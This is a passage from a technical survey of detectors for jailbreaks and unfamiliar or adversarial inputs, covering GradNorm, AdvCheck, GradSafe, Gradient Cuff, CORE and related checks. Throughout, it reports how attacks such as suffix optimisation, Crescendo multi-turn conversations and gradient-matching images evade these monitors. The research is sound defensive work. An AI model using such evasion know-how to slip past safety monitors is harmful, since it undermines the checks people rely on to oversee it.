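|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | reconstruction error and rare features | typos, Shakespeare, poetry | none |
| SAID | similarity to the class's features | unfamiliar and corrupted images | none |
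| Class activation profiles (Oh and colleagues) | proportions of core features | unfamiliar images | none |
| FreqMask-KM, LearnedMask-LoRA | strength of common features; reconstruction error | two new text sources | jailbreaks from HarmBench |

Suresh and colleagues did study jailbreaks, but they counted active features instead of using the energy score, and they compared successful attacks with failed ones. They ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, of which 4,571 succeeded. Successful attacks activated more features at the last token of the prompt. A detector that used only the number of additional features correctly classified 67.4% of the successful attacks and 68.0% of the failed ones. If an operator wanted to let the failed attacks through, the false-alarm rate would be 32%. The experiment included no benign prompts, so it didn't measure how often ordinary users would trigger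 the detector.

In the same study, successful attacks activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, while failed attacks activated 5.3. Some difference was inevitable because the features were chosen for their correlation with success.

Chen and colleagues used jailbreaks from eight attack methods, several of which tune their prompts to the target model. On these attacks alone, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.956 on Llama, 0.966 on GPT-oss and 0.828 on Gemma. They then tried a stronger attack, which adds a suffix to a harmful request and adjusts the suffix until the model complies. It succeeded on 49 of 50 requests on Llama and 47 of 50 on the small Qwen model, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them.

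They call this an adaptive attack, but it targeted only the model's tendency to refuse and did not use the detector's score. The inputs evaded the detector without being designed to. With 50 attempts per model, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 6%. A detector can have a high AUROC on one collection of jailbreaks and still miss a new attack, because the new attack can produce activations whose strengths fall within the normal range. Chen and colleagues claim only that their method detects new unsafe inputs from people who are not trying to evade it.

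## Checks on the size and direction of gradients

Activation checks measure where an input lies relative to normal data. Gradient checks measure how much a loss or a network output would change in response to small changes in the parameters, one layer's activations or the input. They score the gradient by its size, usually a norm, or by its direction, usually its cosine similarity to a stored vector. The result depends on the target the designer assumes, so the same image can have a large gradient for one target and a small one for another.

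### GradNorm

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposes GradNorm, which measures the size of the gradient in the last layer of an image classifier. Because the true label is unknown at inference, GradNorm uses a uniform target that gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The gradient describes how the weights would have to change to make the classifier less sure of its answer.

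Let h be the vector of features that enters the last layer. The layer computes one score per class, f = Wᵀh + b, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the uniform target and p, which differs from the cross-entropy loss only by a constant. Its derivative with respect to each score is therefore the probability minus the target:

∂L/∂fⱼ = pⱼ − 1/C

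The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies feature hᵢ and adds the result to score fⱼ, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = hᵢ (pⱼ − 1/C)

The gradient is thus a grid with one row per feature and one column per class, in which each entry is a feature times an output error. This is called the outer product of the two vectors. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries, and the sum splits into two factors:

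Σᵢⱼ |hᵢ (pⱼ − 1/C)| = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C|)

Here is an example with three features and four classes.

| Prediction | Features | Probabilities | Sum of features | Sum of output errors | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | (3, 0, 1) | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 1.44 | 5.76 |
| Unsure | (1, 2, 1) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Unsure, with weaker features | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
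| Confident and wrong | (0, 3, 1) | (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 1.44 | 5.76 |

GradNorm flags an input when its score is low. It doesn't need a backward pass, because the forward pass already produces both the features and the probabilities. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the gradient has about two million entries, but the score takes only 3,048 absolute values, two sums and one multiplication. GradNorm therefore takes as little compute as a simple activation check, and could be described as one, because it multiplies the size of the features by a measure of confidence.

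Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a classifier trained on ImageNet, using four sets of images from categories it had not learned. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, GradNorm accepted an average of 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. The best of four earlier methods accepted 71.0%, and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 81.7%. GradNorm's average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.747 for the feature sum alone and 0.817 for the output errors alone, so both factors contribute. Gradients from earlier layers, which do require a backward pass, gave worse results. GradNorm also did worse on larger networks. Its AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.789 when the network was three times as wide.

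The choice of target matters a great deal. If the target is the predicted class instead, the sum of output errors becomes 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the highest probability. This sum is 0.06 for the confident predictions in the example and 1.2 for the unsure ones, which tends to make gradients smaller for normal images. But normal images also tend to have larger features, which make gradients larger. These opposing effects probably explain why Huang and colleagues found that the scores of normal and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily with this target. On one collection of scenes, switching to the uniform target reduced the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for normal ones by 48 percentage points.

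With many classes, the output errors also barely reflect uncertainty between a few classes. For 1,000 classes, the errors sum to 1.998 if the classifier assigns all probability to one class and 1.996 if it splits the probability evenly between two. The sum falls substantially only when the probability is spread over many classes.

An adversarial image can get a normal score. The one in the last row of the example scores the same as the correct prediction, because the sum of output errors doesn't depend on which class has the high probability. As the experiment on softmax confidence showed, PGD can make a classifier more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. GradNorm could then detect the image only if its feature sum were unusually small, and PGD doesn't have to shrink the features. Huang and colleagues' main experiments test unfamiliar photographs rather than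 attacks, so the AUROC of 0.863 doesn't show how well GradNorm would detect PGD images.

### AdvCheck

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCheck*, do target adversarial images. They use what they call the local gradient, which is taken with respect to a layer's output rather than its weights:

μ(x) = ∂y_c/∂φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the output of the chosen layer and y_c is the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. The local gradient measures how much that confidence would change if the layer's output changed slightly. Chen and colleagues report values up to a thousand times larger for attacked images than for ordinary ones.

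The method builds a detector from 10 or 15 correctly classified images. It adds random noise to them until the classifier gets them wrong, which gives 200 or 300 misclassified versions. A small network then learns to distinguish the local gradients of the original images from those of the misclassified versions. The operator needs no examples of real attacks, because the noisy images stand in for them.

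Chen and colleagues tested the detector with six classifiers and eight attacks. It caught 92.9% to 100% of the attacked images. The false-alarm rate was 5% for one ImageNet classifier and below 1% for the other five. Checking one image took 0.35 seconds, compared with more than 11 minutes for the slowest competing method. Detection of FGSM attacks stayed above 95% when the team moved the check to other layers.

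The meaning of the local gradient is less clear. The paper defines y_c as the score before the softmax, but this is hard to reconcile with the reported results. If only one linear layer follows the chosen layer, as is standard in some of the networks tested, the derivative of that score is the linear layer's weights for the predicted class. Every image assigned to the same class would then have the same local gradient, whether attacked or not, so no detector could use it to tell those images apart.

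The results make more sense if y_c is the probability after the softmax. With two classes, its derivative is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. This factor is about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999 and 0.24, or 2,400 times larger, when p is 0.6. On this reading, a large local gradient mostly indicates low confidence. Images with just enough noise to change their class lie close to a decision boundary and would have large local gradients. But an attack that continued until the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of 99.99% would produce an image with a small local gradient, much as with GradNorm.

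Chen and colleagues report detection rates above 96% for PGD, so either the classifiers were only modestly confident about the attacked images or the pattern of the gradient carries information beyond its size. Knowing the classifiers' confidence on these images would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

The test conditions also favoured the detector. PGD could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, nearly ten times the largest change in the softmax experiment. The attacked images were made from training images, which classifiers usually recognise more confidently than new ones, so the contrast may be weaker on new photographs. The detector also flagged about 97% of natural mistakes, such as images misclassified because of simulated bad weather, so an alarm suggests that the classifier may be wrong, but not that anyone attacked it.

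Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that change the prediction while keeping the local gradient close to that of the original image. A parameter λ sets how much weight the attack puts on producing the wrong answer, and a lower value puts more weight on matching the original gradient. For the ImageNet classifier, detection fell from 94.4% at λ = 2 to 81.6% at λ = 0.8, the lowest value tested. Attacks with a still lower λ might have evaded the detector more often.

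### GradSafe

For language models, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, use the direction of the gradient. They hypothesise that making a safety-trained model more likely to answer an unsafe prompt with "Sure" would require undoing part of its safety training. The gradients for different unsafe prompts should then point in similar directions, at least for the parameters that matter most for safety. Their method finds those parameters with only four example prompts:

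1. Take two unsafe prompts (such as a request for fake news) and two safe ones (such as a request for a cake recipe). Pair each with the reply "Sure", and compute the gradient of that reply's loss.
2. Cut the gradient of every weight matrix into rows and columns. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this gives about 2.5 million slices.
3. In each slice, average the two unsafe gradients to form a reference. Compute the cosine of each of the four gradients with this reference.
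4. Keep the slice if the average cosine for the unsafe prompts exceeds that for the safe prompts by more than 1. About 8% of slices pass, or roughly 200,000.
5. Pair a new prompt with "Sure", compute its cosine with the reference in each kept slice, and average the results. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds 0.25.

Suppose the two unsafe prompts give the gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2) in one slice. The reference is (1.5, 1.5), and each unsafe gradient has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If both safe prompts give (−1, 0), their cosine with the reference is −0.71, so the difference is 1.66 and the method keeps the slice. If they both give (1, 0) instead, their cosine is 0.71 and the method discards the slice because the difference is 0.24.

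A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the difference can exceed 1 only if the safe cosines average below zero. The method therefore keeps the slices in which the gradients of safe prompts point partly in the opposite direction. The requirement on the unsafe prompts is weaker, because even two perpendicular gradients of equal length have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. A slice can pass even if the unsafe prompts have little in common. More unsafe examples would reduce this problem, and they did improve the results.

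Xie and colleagues evaluated the method on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones designed to look unsafe. They used AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against the share of unsafe prompts detected. A random detector's AUPRC roughly equals the share of prompts that are unsafe, which is 0.44 on XSTest.

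| Test on XSTest | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Standard method, with the reply "Sure" | 0.936 |
| Reply "I'm sorry" instead | 0.914 |
| Reply "I" instead | 0.687 |
| Two unsafe examples drawn at random from ten | 0.911 on average |
| All ten unsafe examples | 0.932 |
| Llama 2 without safety training | 0.574 |

The low score without safety training supports the hypothesis about why the method works. It also means the detector depends on the safety training that attackers try to get around, and that an operator can't assume it will work on a new model. The score also varies with the choice of examples. With two unsafe examples chosen at random, the AUPRC had a standard deviation of 0.042 across draws.

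These results were good for 2024. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 labelled examples to recognise unsafe text, had an AUPRC of 0.889 on XSTest. On ToxicChat, its AUPRC was 0.635, compared with 0.755 for GradSafe. At the threshold of 0.25, however, GradSafe missed a third of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe. On XSTest, it caught 95% of the unsafe prompts, but its precision of 0.856 implies that it also flagged about 32 of the 250 safe prompts (13%).

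The method needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt, roughly three times the computation of a forward pass alone. It can't use GradNorm's shortcut for the last layer because the slices it keeps come from throughout the network. A full gradient for 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes per value, as much as the model itself, although an implementation can discard the slices it doesn't need. Xie and colleagues don't report the time per prompt.

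Other researchers later tested GradSafe on LLaVA, a model that processes both images and text. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.851 for GradSafe, compared with 0.994 for the Mahalanobis distance on the activations of a middle layer. The paper also describes gradient methods as impractical for systems with heavy traffic. The comparison gives the Mahalanobis distance an advantage, because its reference set and the benign test inputs came from the same collection. Even so, an operator would need a good reason to run a backward pass when a check on activations takes less compute and performs better.

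### Gradient Cuff

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, start from the observation that a model may refuse a jailbreak prompt on one attempt and answer it on another. They define the refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse. To estimate it, they let the model answer the prompt N times and count the responses that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot":

f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals)/N

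If the model refuses more than half the time, the system rejects the prompt at once. Otherwise, it uses the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the input, not the parameters, to check how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the prompt.

Backpropagation can't supply this gradient, because sampling text and searching it for phrases are not differentiable operations. Hu and colleagues therefore add a small random vector μu to the embedding of every token (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) and estimate the refusal loss again. They repeat this with P random vectors and combine the results:

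g(x) = Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x))/μ] uᵢ

The system rejects a prompt if the norm of g(x) exceeds a threshold, because a large norm means that slight noise changes how likely the model is to answer. A jailbreak may depend on exact wording that noise disrupts, but a model would normally answer an ordinary question with or without the noise.

The thresholds are easier to interpret as changes in the refusal rate. Hu and colleagues use μ = 0.02 and P = 10, and the models' embeddings have 4,096 entries. Random vectors with that many entries have a norm of about 64 and are nearly perpendicular, so if the sum is divided by P, its norm is about 1,010 times the typical change in the refusal rate. The published formula omits the division by P, but the reported norms fit well with it included, since the largest is 1,013, about what a change from no refusals to all refusals would produce.

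The threshold of 429 on Llama 2 therefore corresponds to a typical change of about 42 percentage points, and the threshold of 131 on Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter chat model, to about 13 points. Prompts from GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, had a median norm of 1,013 on Llama 2, so slight noise completely reversed the model's tendency to refuse for at least half of them.

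The low threshold on Vicuna leaves little room for sampling error. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and noise does not change this rate. With ten responses per estimate, the difference between two estimates still has a standard deviation of about 13 points, enough to bring the norm close to the threshold. A harmless prompt about a sensitive topic could therefore set off an alarm just because the model sometimes refuses it.

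The operator sets the threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate. For example, with 1,000 benign prompts and a target of 5%, the system can reject up to 50. If the check on refusals already rejects 12, the operator sets the gradient-norm threshold just below the 38 highest values among the rest. This controls the combined false-alarm rate of the two checks, but only for prompts like those used to set the threshold.

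With a 5% target, Gradient Cuff had the following results on 100 benign prompts and six kinds of attack, each built from 100 harmful requests. The rejection rates include attacks that passed the checks but that the model itself refused.

| | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on benign prompts | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Attacks rejected, without the gradient check | 69.8% | 29.6% |
| Attacks rejected, with the gradient check | 88.3% | 74.3% |

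The gradient check therefore accounts for 18.5 percentage points on Llama 2 and 44.7 on Vicuna. These figures are averages, and rejection rates differed widely between attacks. On Vicuna, the system rejected every request encoded in Base64 but only 49% of those from AutoDAN, which writes fluent jailbreak prompts. In another attack, PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR to the defence, its rejection rate on Vicuna fell from 69% to 36%. The benign prompts came from real users, but Hu and colleagues had removed toxic, incomplete and very short ones, so false alarms could be more frequent on unfiltered traffic.

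Gradient Cuff takes much more computation than GradSafe. It needs N responses to the original prompt and N to each of the P altered versions, or N(P + 1) in all. With N = P = 10, that is 110 responses before the user sees any answer, unless the first ten lead to a rejection. Hu and colleagues report that generating ten times as many responses in parallel can take only 1.3 times as long, but the hardware still does the extra computation.

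### GradSafe on whole conversations

These results from 2024 all concern single prompts. In 2026, Sheta and colleagues tested whether GradSafe also works when an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. They applied the same scoring rule to a sliding window over the user's messages. A window of three turns, for example, joins the latest message to the two before it. The conversation's score is the highest score of any window. They also tried scoring all the user's messages as a single text.

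The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, and the main target was Llama 3.1 8B. The 2,000 benign WildChat conversations matched the attacks in number of turns, so turn count could not distinguish the two. The 183 synthetic conversations did not match the attacks in this way, and most had only two turns.

| Measure | Synthetic benign conversations | Real benign conversations |
|---|---|---|
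| AUROC, three-turn window | 0.984 | 0.761 |
| False alarms, three-turn window | 8.7% | 90.9% |
| AUROC, all messages together | 0.978 | 0.738 |
| False alarms, all messages together | 15.3% | 90.7% |

Both false-alarm rates in each row use the threshold chosen on the synthetic data. The rule for choosing it raised the false-alarm rates further. Sheta and colleagues picked the threshold with the best F1 score on a benchmark with nearly three times as many attacks as benign conversations. With that mix, missing another one per cent of the attacks lowers F1 about as much as flagging another three per cent of the benign conversations, so the rule favours a low threshold. An operator would want a much higher threshold for ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare.

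But a better threshold can't make up for an AUROC of 0.761. With the threshold reset to give 10% false alarms on the real conversations, the three-turn window caught 40.0% of the attacks. Single turns caught the most, at 50.8%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were attacks, the single-turn monitor would catch about 51 of them and flag 990 benign conversations, so about 95% of its alarms would be false.

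Sheta and colleagues kept the jailbreaks in the WildChat sample, since real traffic includes them, but counted them as benign, so these figures may be slightly pessimistic. The results also varied widely with the amount of context, the kind of attack and the model. The table gives AUROCs with the WildChat conversations as the benign class.

| Text scored | Human-written attacks, Llama | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human-written attacks, Qwen |
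|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| Two turns | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| Three turns | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven turns | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All messages together | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Crescendo attacks, the detector performs at chance on single turns and well below chance on longer windows, where the attacks usually score lower than benign conversations. Flagging low scores instead would not solve the problem, because human-written attacks tend to score high. Sheta and colleagues looked through the successful attacks and found that their messages used neutral, formal language. The user typically began with a historical, fictional or policy question and narrowed it until the model supplied the harmful content, which is not part of the detector's input. Real benign conversations can be more emotional or touch on more sensitive subjects than these attacks.

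Conversation length may also have contributed. The successful Crescendo attacks averaged 3.1 user turns, whereas the benign conversations matched the human-written attacks, and 580 of the 2,000 were long. Taking the highest score of any window tends to raise the scores of longer conversations. Length can't be the full explanation, since the AUROC was also low when the detector scored all the messages once. A comparison with benign conversations of the same length would show how much of the gap is due to length.

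Llama Guard 3, a later version of the text classifier, did even worse under the same conditions, with an AUROC of 0.453 on the human-written attacks and 0.148 on Crescendo with three-turn windows. It normally reads the model's responses as well, so this is not a fair test of its usual performance. Still, the Crescendo result suggests that the user's side of such a conversation contains little for any detector to find before the model replies.

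On Qwen2.5 7B, the detector was only slightly better than chance on the human-written attacks. Sheta and colleagues built a new reference direction for this model with the same procedure, so the poor result doesn't come from reusing Llama's reference direction. An unlucky choice of parameters or example prompts may partly explain it, because they built only one reference direction per model, and Xie and colleagues had found that results vary with the examples. Llama's threshold produced false-alarm rates of 39% to 83% on Qwen. An operator would therefore have to retest the method and reset its threshold for every new model.

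### Whether extra turns dilute the gradient

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline with longer windows on Llama to gradient dilution. In their explanation, a harmful turn contributes a gradient in the unsafe direction, while each benign turn contributes one in an unrelated direction. If the harmful part has length 1 and lies exactly along the reference direction, its cosine is 1. Adding a perpendicular part of length 1 lowers the cosine to 0.71, and adding one of length 2 instead lowers it to 0.45, because the harmful part stays the same length but makes up less of the total.

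Several results on Llama fit this account. The AUROC fell steadily as the window grew from one turn to seven, and the difference between one and three turns (0.049, with a 95% interval of 0.033 to 0.064) is too large to be chance. Single turns also beat longer windows for each of the six types of human-written attack that had enough examples to compare. In conversations with at least seven user turns, single turns reached an AUROC of 0.862, while all the messages together reached 0.741.

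However, these AUROCs are only indirect evidence of dilution, which the study didn't measure in the gradients. An AUROC can fall because attacks score lower or because benign conversations score higher. Benign scores might rise, for instance, if longer windows include more text that happens to resemble an unsafe prompt. The arithmetic above is also only an analogy, because the gradient for a joined text is not the sum of the gradients for its parts. The model processes all the turns together, and the loss is that of the single reply "Sure" after the whole text.

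Some results fit the dilution account less well. In the longest conversations on Llama, two-turn windows did about as well as single turns (AUROC 0.8625 against 0.8622), even though they include an extra message. On Qwen, the AUROC hardly changed with window size, and scoring all the messages together gave the best result, as Sheta and colleagues acknowledge. Dilution also doesn't explain why Crescendo attacks score below benign conversations, because extra text should weaken the signal in both.

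Attempts to remove the effect of the benign context also failed. Subtracting a score for the context or dividing by it lowered the AUROC from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717. Projecting out the directions that benign gradients occupy lowered it from 0.779 to 0.704 in a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 benign conversations. If the context only added unrelated noise, removing it should have helped. Sheta and colleagues conclude that the benign and unsafe parts overlap, so that removing one also removes some of the other. That is plausible, but it contradicts the simple version of dilution, which assumes that the parts are perpendicular.

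They also built a reference direction from multi-turn attacks to check whether the original was unsuited to conversations. The new direction scored 0.751 and the original 0.781, but a difference of 0.03 means little with only 20 attacks and 20 benign conversations. It therefore remains possible that longer windows do worse because joined messages look unlike the single prompts that define the original direction.

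Short windows had a measured advantage on one Llama model, but dilution is still only a hypothesis for why. A direct test would keep a harmful turn fixed, add benign turns one at a time, and record the gradient's cosine and length after each addition.

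## Orthogonality checks on activations and gradients

An orthogonality check finds the few directions along which normal activations or gradients vary, removes them from a vector, and treats whatever remains as suspect. Removing the directions that benign gradients occupy did not help GradSafe with multi-turn attacks, but an orthogonality check also measures how much of the vector remains.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) examines ResNet-50, an image classifier whose last layer receives 2,048 features. It found that 512 directions covered 95% of the variation in those features, so normal images have about 5% of their squared distance from the mean in the other 1,536 directions. A vector pointing in a random direction would have 75% there. Unfamiliar images fall in between because they pass through the same network and trigger many of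 the same features.

### Splitting a vector into a projection and a residual

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to factorise a matrix, finds the directions. The check works as follows:

1. Collect n reference activations, subtract their mean, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Factorise X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, ordered by how much the reference activations vary along them. The squares of the singular values σᵢ in Σ measure that variation.
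3. Keep the first k directions, U_k, where k is the smallest number for which σ₁² + … + σ_k² reaches a chosen share of the total, such as 95%.
4. Subtract the same mean from a new activation to get x, and split x into its projection p = U_k U_kᵀ x and its orthogonal residual r = x − p.
5. Compute the residual ratio ‖r‖/‖x‖, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

The projection p and the residual r are perpendicular, so ‖x‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖r‖². The ratio ‖r‖/‖x‖ lies between 0 and 1 and equals the sine of the angle between x and the normal subspace. The threshold should come from normal inputs not used in the SVD, because the inputs used to fit the subspace tend to have smaller residuals than new ones.

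Suppose activations have three coordinates (x, y, z) with mean zero, and normal activations lie close to the plane z = 0. Projecting an activation onto this plane then keeps x and y, and the residual keeps z.

| Activation | Projection | Residual length | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0.5) | (3, 4, 0) | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| (3, 4, 5) | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.71 |
| (30, 40, 5) | (30, 40, 0) | 5 | 0.10 |

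With a threshold of 0.5 on the ratio, only (3, 4, 5) triggers an alarm. A check on the residual's length would give (3, 4, 5) and (30, 40, 5) the same score, although (30, 40, 5) points almost along the normal plane. Moving to an extreme position within the plane never raises either score and can lower the ratio, as in the last row, but it would raise the Mahalanobis distance. The residual's length is the linear counterpart of an SAE's reconstruction error.

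### Directions that barely affect the output

Zöngür and colleagues choose their subspace from the classifier's weights instead of the data. The last layer computes the class scores Wa from the features a, and W has one row per class. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the null space of W, which contains the directions that have no effect on any score, has at least 1,048 dimensions. Another direction raises every class score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Zöngür and colleagues apply SVD to W and call all directions with small singular values "insignificant".

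Features that don't affect the class scores can still reveal unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the scores depend only on the first two of three features. A familiar image with features (5, 1, 2) and an unfamiliar one with features (5, 1, −3) then get identical scores and therefore identical confidence, so only the third feature can separate them.

Training also affects the two kinds of direction differently. It rewards activations that align with a known class, and the network learns to produce this alignment for unfamiliar images too. Training applies no such pressure along the null space, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the features, Wᵀ(p − y), has no component there. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that the features along these directions behave like those of a randomly initialised network, which still carry information about the image. The comparison is loose, since training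 changes the earlier layers and so can change the features in every direction. However, the argument requires only that the features along these directions depend on the image and that training has not pulled them towards the known classes.

ActSub splits the features into decisive and insignificant parts with about the same average length. It uses cosine similarity to compare the direction of the insignificant part with that of the most similar examples from a tenth of the training set. For the decisive part, it rescales the activations and computes a confidence measure, log Σ exp(fⱼ), over the class scores fⱼ. The final score combines the similarity and confidence measures.

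The table shows how the cosine comparison alone performed with different subspaces. Near images resemble the ImageNet classes and far images do not. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar images that a method misses when it flags 5% of normal ones.

| Directions compared | AUROC, near | FPR95, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the data's 512 main directions | 0.641 | 75.8% | 0.716 | 63.0% |
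| The same, plus the direction that raises all scores equally | 0.657 | 78.4% | 0.906 | 34.9% |
| Null space of W | 0.664 | 77.6% | 0.922 | 31.1% |
| Small singular values of W | 0.675 | 76.3% | 0.927 | 29.5% |

The subspace from the data had the lowest AUROC. Most of the gap on far images is explained by a single direction, which raises all class scores equally. The classifier ignores this direction, but normal images vary a lot along it, so an ordinary residual leaves it out. These results don't show how well a residual ratio would do, because ActSub compares directions within the residual and ignores its length.

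On near images, every choice performed poorly, and the same comparison on the full activation did better (0.718). The insignificant part was also weak on MobileNetV2, a smaller network, where its AUROC averaged 0.762 over four image collections, compared with 0.899 on ResNet-50. This may be because MobileNetV2 has 1,280 features for the same 1,000 classes, which guarantees only 280 null directions.

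### Perturbing the residual

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fit their subspace to the data. Their method, P-OCS, multiplies the residual r of a new image by a random matrix A and scores how far the activation moves. The projection stays fixed, so one step moves the activation by

‖(A − I) r‖

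which is the length of the residual under a random weighting. If A mixed in only a random rotation Q, so that A = (1 − ε)I + εQ, this would equal ε‖(Q − I) r‖. In many dimensions Qr is nearly perpendicular to r, so the score would be about 1.41ε‖r‖ and would rank images almost exactly as the plain residual length does. The full method also rescales the coordinates at random, with new draws for each image. This adds noise but no information about the image.

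The reported results are hard to trust. On photographs of skin diseases, P-OCS reached an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of 0%, but the preprint doesn't specify which images served as the unfamiliar ones. It also lists an AUROC of 0.998 and an FPR95 of 42.0% for a version without perturbation, which cannot both be right. If 42% of unfamiliar images score as more normal than the lowest-scoring 5% of normal images, then at least 2.1% of pairs of one normal and one unfamiliar image are ranked in the wrong order, so the AUROC can be at most 0.979. The ImageNet results appear only as bar charts without numerical values.

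### CORE

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, define the residual with respect to one vector, the weights w that the classifier uses for its predicted class. They split the features z into

z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥

This residual lacks only one direction, so it still varies a lot across normal images, and its length would be of little use. CORE therefore scores its direction. For each class, it stores the average direction m of the training images' residuals, and it computes cos(z⊥, m) for a new image assigned to that class. It adds this to ActSub's confidence measure, after scaling both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images.

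For example, let w = (1, 0, 0) and m = (0, 1, 0). Images with features (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) both have a class score of 3 and a residual of length 4, so a check on either quantity cannot separate them. CORE can, because their residuals' cosines with m are 1 and 0.

Yang and colleagues tested CORE on five networks, each with eight collections of unfamiliar images.

| Network and normal data | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, residual alone | AUROC, CORE | FPR95, CORE |
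|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.821 | 73.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.867 | 51.2% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 61.8% |
| Swin, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 37.2% |
| Average | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.849 | 59.2% |

CORE's average AUROC of 0.849 was the highest of the 17 methods compared. The residual helped on every network, most of all on Swin, one of the two transformers tested. With only about 13 training images per ImageNet class, CORE's AUROC was within 0.8 percentage points of its result with the whole training set. However, at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images, it missed 59.2% of unfamiliar ones on average. On ResNet-18, adding the residual lowered the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.774 when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, whose images resemble the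 CIFAR-100 classes.

Yang and colleagues attribute CORE's consistency to its two scores using orthogonal parts of the features, which should make their failures approximately independent. They describe the residual as everything the classifier discards, but it can affect the scores of all the other classes, and therefore the confidence measure, which sums over them. Even orthogonal parts of a vector can be statistically related. On normal images, the correlation between the two scores was below 0.1 for three networks but 0.32 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for WideResNet.

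### GradOrth

*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied projection to gradients. It takes ten random images per ImageNet class, records the features that enter the last layer, and applies SVD to them without subtracting the mean. It keeps enough directions to cover 97% of the features' total squared length. For a new image, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights, projects it onto the subspace spanned by those directions, and uses the length of the projection as the score. It flags images with low scores, using a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

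A matrix has two sides, and it matters which one the method projects. The last-layer gradient is the outer product G = e xᵀ, where e is the output error (one entry per class) and x is the feature vector. If the columns of S are the k directions kept, Behpour and colleagues compute

G S Sᵀ = e (S Sᵀ x)ᵀ

The projection therefore acts on the features and leaves the output error unchanged. The length of an outer product is the product of the two lengths, so the score is

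‖G S Sᵀ‖ = ‖e‖ × ‖S Sᵀ x‖

GradOrth multiplies the length of the projected features by the length of the output error. Like GradNorm, it needs no backward pass and is in effect an activation check weighted by a term that depends on the classifier's confidence.

GradOrth does not measure the part of the gradient orthogonal to the subspace, despite its name. If the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, the activations (3, 4, 0.5) and (3, 4, 5) both have projections of length 5, so GradOrth gives them the same score when their output errors are equally long. Behpour and colleagues infer that a gradient with a large orthogonal part has a small projection, which follows only if the gradient's total length is fixed.

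The method's description also does not specify which label the loss uses for a new image. If it used the predicted label, confident predictions would get low scores, and the method would tend to flag the most familiar images. The experiments therefore plausibly used something closer to GradNorm's uniform target.

The papers on GradOrth, ActSub and CORE all tested ResNet-50 on the same four sets of unfamiliar images: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures.

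| Method | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, as run by Behpour and colleagues | 0.873 | 40.3% |
| GradOrth without SVD | 0.907 | 32.7% |
| GradOrth | 0.959 | 18.9% |
| ActSub, insignificant part only | 0.899 | 44.3% |
| ActSub, decisive part only | 0.948 | 21.8% |
| ActSub | 0.967 | 15.1% |
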